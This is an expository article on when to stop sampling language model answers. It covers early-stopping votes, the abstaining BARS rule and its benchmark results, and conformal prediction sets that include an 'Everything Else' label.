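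Some uses of language models, such as code completion, come close to these conditions. A bad suggestion wastes a moment of the programmer's time, and drawing more samples delays every suggestion. A model's probabilities are also less accurate than the argument assumes. This can strengthen the case for few samples, because extra samples help less when the model's most probable answer is often wrong.

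The argument weakens when a rare outcome carries a large loss. Vul and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of Russian roulette, in which one of a revolver's six chambers is loaded. Someone who imagines only one outcome has a five in six chance of imagining survival and deciding to play. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu calculate in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that a person would need 51 samples to decline the game 99.99% of the time. For a disaster with a probability of one in a million, a person would need almost 700,000 samples for an even chance of imagining it at least once.

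Their solution is to imagine extreme outcomes more often than they occur and give each one less weight, a form of importance sampling. People also seem to think harder when more is at stake. Across 25 experiments on guessing, Vul and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between the stakes and the number of samples that people's choices implied (both on logarithmic scales).

### Deciding while sampling

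A vote can often stop early without changing the result. In a vote over five samples, an answer with three votes has already won. If there are two possible answers and one has probability 0.9, stopping as soon as either answer has three votes takes 3.3 samples on average instead of five.

Other rules save more samples by accepting a small risk of error. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes rules that count the votes for each answer after every sample and stop once the counts identify the most probable answer with enough confidence. According to *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026), such a rule needs only the counts for the two most common answers and a combined count for the rest. When the allowed error is very small, this takes no more samples on average than tracking every answer. Prior information about how the model's answers are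 distributed further reduces the number of samples needed.

Checking the results after every sample makes a misleading result more likely. If two answers are equally probable, five samples have a 6% chance of all agreeing. But a tester who checks after each of 16 samples has a 37% chance of seeing five matching answers in a row at some point. Stopping at the first such run would often lead the tester to see a clear winner where there is none. The tester can avoid this by using wider margins of error that hold for every possible stopping point at once.

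Using a Bayesian estimate is another way to avoid the problem, because the estimate depends only on the prior and the data, not on why the tester stopped. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends continuing a test until the estimate is precise enough for its purpose, such as comparing two models. This works only if the order of the results carries no information, so the decision to stop can be unreliable if the model changes during the test.

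### A rule that can refuse

Sometimes the answers are so evenly matched that no affordable number of samples will separate them. BARS, the method in which Liu and colleagues studied close votes, can refuse to answer in such cases. The user sets a maximum number of samples and a tolerated error rate. After each sample, the software estimates the top-two gap and subtracts a margin of error. There are then three possible results:

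- **Early stop:** If the reduced gap is above a threshold, the software samples until it sees a run of matching answers, then returns the most common answer overall. It calculates how long the run must be from the error rate.
- **Full vote:** If the gap stays below the threshold for a set number of samples, the software checks whether the remaining samples could still settle the vote. If so, it draws them all and returns the winner.
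- **Refusal:** If the remaining samples are too few, it returns no answer.

BARS has two modes, which differ mainly in the margin of error. The proven mode uses a wide margin that holds at every stopping point, and it needs an upper limit on the number of possible answers. With a cautious choice of run length, it keeps the chance of returning an answer other than the model's most probable one below a chosen level. That chance is calculated over all questions, including those BARS refuses to answer, so the error rate among the answers it gives can be higher.

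This guarantee takes many samples. With ten possible answers, BARS needs about 200 samples to confirm a gap of 0.8, 2,000 for a gap of 0.4 and 22,000 for a gap of 0.2. In simulations with a limit of 1,000 samples, the proven mode returned an answer every time when the gap was 0.8, but it used 997 samples on average. When the gap was 0.4, it returned an answer only 3% of the time.

The practical mode uses a narrower margin, usually two standard errors, and has no proven guarantee. Suppose seven of eight samples agree, so the estimated gap is 0.75. Subtracting the margin of 0.47 leaves 0.28, just below the threshold of 0.3 used in the tests with a language model. If the ninth sample also agrees, the gap minus its margin rises to 0.36, and BARS can move towards an early stop.

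In the same simulations, the practical mode used an average of 14 samples for a gap of 0.8 and 40 for a gap of 0.4, with no errors in 300 runs at each gap. It was much less reliable for small gaps. At a gap of 0.05, it answered 18% of the time, and 31% of those answers were wrong, although the tolerated error rate was 5%. Another weakness is that when all the samples agree, their observed variance is zero and the margin disappears, so BARS requires a minimum number of samples before it can stop.

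Liu and colleagues tested the practical mode on 80 questions each from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The small model Qwen2.5-7B had answered each question 16 times, and every rule drew its samples from those answers. The table compares BARS with ordinary votes and with a simple rule that stops when a window of three samples agrees.

| Rule | GSM8K: answered | Correct when answered | Samples | MATH: answered | Correct when answered | Samples |
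|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 8 | 100% | 88.8% | 8 | 100% | 70.0% | 8 |
| Vote of 16 | 100% | 88.8% | 16 | 100% | 73.8% | 16 |
| Three in agreement | 100% | 88.8% | 4.3 | 100% | 73.8% | 6.0 |
| BARS | 81.2% | 93.8% | 6.2 | 50.0% | 82.5% | 7.8 |

On GSM8K, BARS used 22.3% fewer samples than a vote over eight samples but declined to answer 18.8% of the questions. On MATH, it declined half. Its higher accuracy comes entirely from leaving out harder questions, since a vote over 16 samples was just as accurate on the questions BARS answered. With only 80 questions per set, the difference in accuracy could also be chance.

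The simple rule is better for saving samples. It used fewer samples than BARS while matching the accuracy of the full vote and answering every question. With refusals turned off, BARS needed 7.7 samples on GSM8K and 11.8 on MATH.

A vote of 16 samples would have correctly answered 10 of the 15 declined GSM8K questions and 26 of the 40 declined MATH questions. Declining them is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong medical dose may do that much harm, but a wrong homework answer probably doesn't. Like any vote, BARS also can't detect when a model is consistently wrong.

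### Returning a set of answers

A system can return several answers instead of one and guarantee that a correct one is usually among them. Conformal prediction aims to do this, using example questions with known answers to set its thresholds. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but only if the new questions come from the same distribution as the examples.

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to decide when to stop sampling. The software draws responses one at a time and adds each to a set unless it seems poor or too similar to an earlier one. It stops when a confidence score for the set passes a threshold. If every response had the same known chance p of being acceptable, the software could count samples instead, and stop once the chance that none was acceptable fell to the share of such failures the user tolerates. With p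 = 0.3 and a tolerated share of 10%, that takes seven samples.

Since p is unknown and varies between prompts, the researchers try different thresholds on the example questions. Suppose they tolerate 20% failures, and one threshold fails on 80 of 500 examples, or 16%. If its true failure rate were 20%, a result this good would occur only about 1% of the time, so the threshold passes. (Trying many thresholds requires a stricter test.)

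In experiments on X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, the average failure rate stayed within the chosen limit. But the researchers capped sampling at 20 responses per prompt, so the method can't guarantee an arbitrarily low failure rate. If 30% of prompts produce no acceptable response in 20 samples, no threshold can bring the failure rate below 30%.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* removes this limit by adding a label, "Everything Else", that stands for every answer not yet sampled. A set with this label always counts as containing the correct answer but tells the user very little, so the method is designed to use the label as rarely as possible.

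To decide when to stop, it estimates how much the next sample would reduce the missing mass:

expected reduction ≈ 2 × number of groups seen exactly twice / k².

In the houseplant example, one cause appeared exactly twice in ten responses, so the next sample should reduce the missing mass by about two percentage points. The tester stops sampling when the expected reduction falls below a threshold chosen to keep the average number of samples within budget.

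The method then scores each sampled answer as 1 minus its estimated probability, and "Everything Else" as 2 minus the estimated missing mass. The set includes everything that scores at or below a cutoff. For a 95% guarantee, the cutoff is chosen so that about 95% of the correct answers to the example questions score at or below it. "Everything Else" never scores lower than a sampled answer, so the method adds it only when the sampled answers aren't enough.

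On GSM8K, with a 95% guarantee and the same average number of samples, 16% of the sets contained the label, compared with 70% for the 2023 method, to which the researchers had added the same label. The improvement was smaller on questions about dates, where, with a 70% guarantee, the label appeared in 25% of sets instead of 32%.

A later test in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) was much less favourable. Azizi drew 50 answers per question for 29 combinations of model and question set. With a 90% guarantee, the scoring method attached the catch-all label to every prediction set in 24 of the 29 combinations. Azizi did not reproduce the stopping rule, so the test covered only part of the method.

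If a model keeps giving the same few wrong answers, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass can be zero, which gives "Everything Else" its highest possible score of 2. When this happens on more than 10% of the example questions, a 90% guarantee requires a cutoff of 2, and every set then includes the label "Everything Else". The estimated missing mass predicted whether the correct answer was absent only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55 (chance is 0.5).

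Azizi trained a detector on several signals, including how much the answers varied when the model first reworded the question. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.78 and attached the label to 46% of sets, while still meeting the 90% target on average. But the correct answer was missing from the samples in only 57% of the sets it labeled.

Without the label, the guarantee can't exceed the share of questions whose correct answer appears among the samples. With 50 answers per question, this share was 61% for Qwen3-8B and 66% for Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the shares were 35% and 37%. If no correct answer appears in 50 samples, giving the model a reference source may therefore help more than further sampling.
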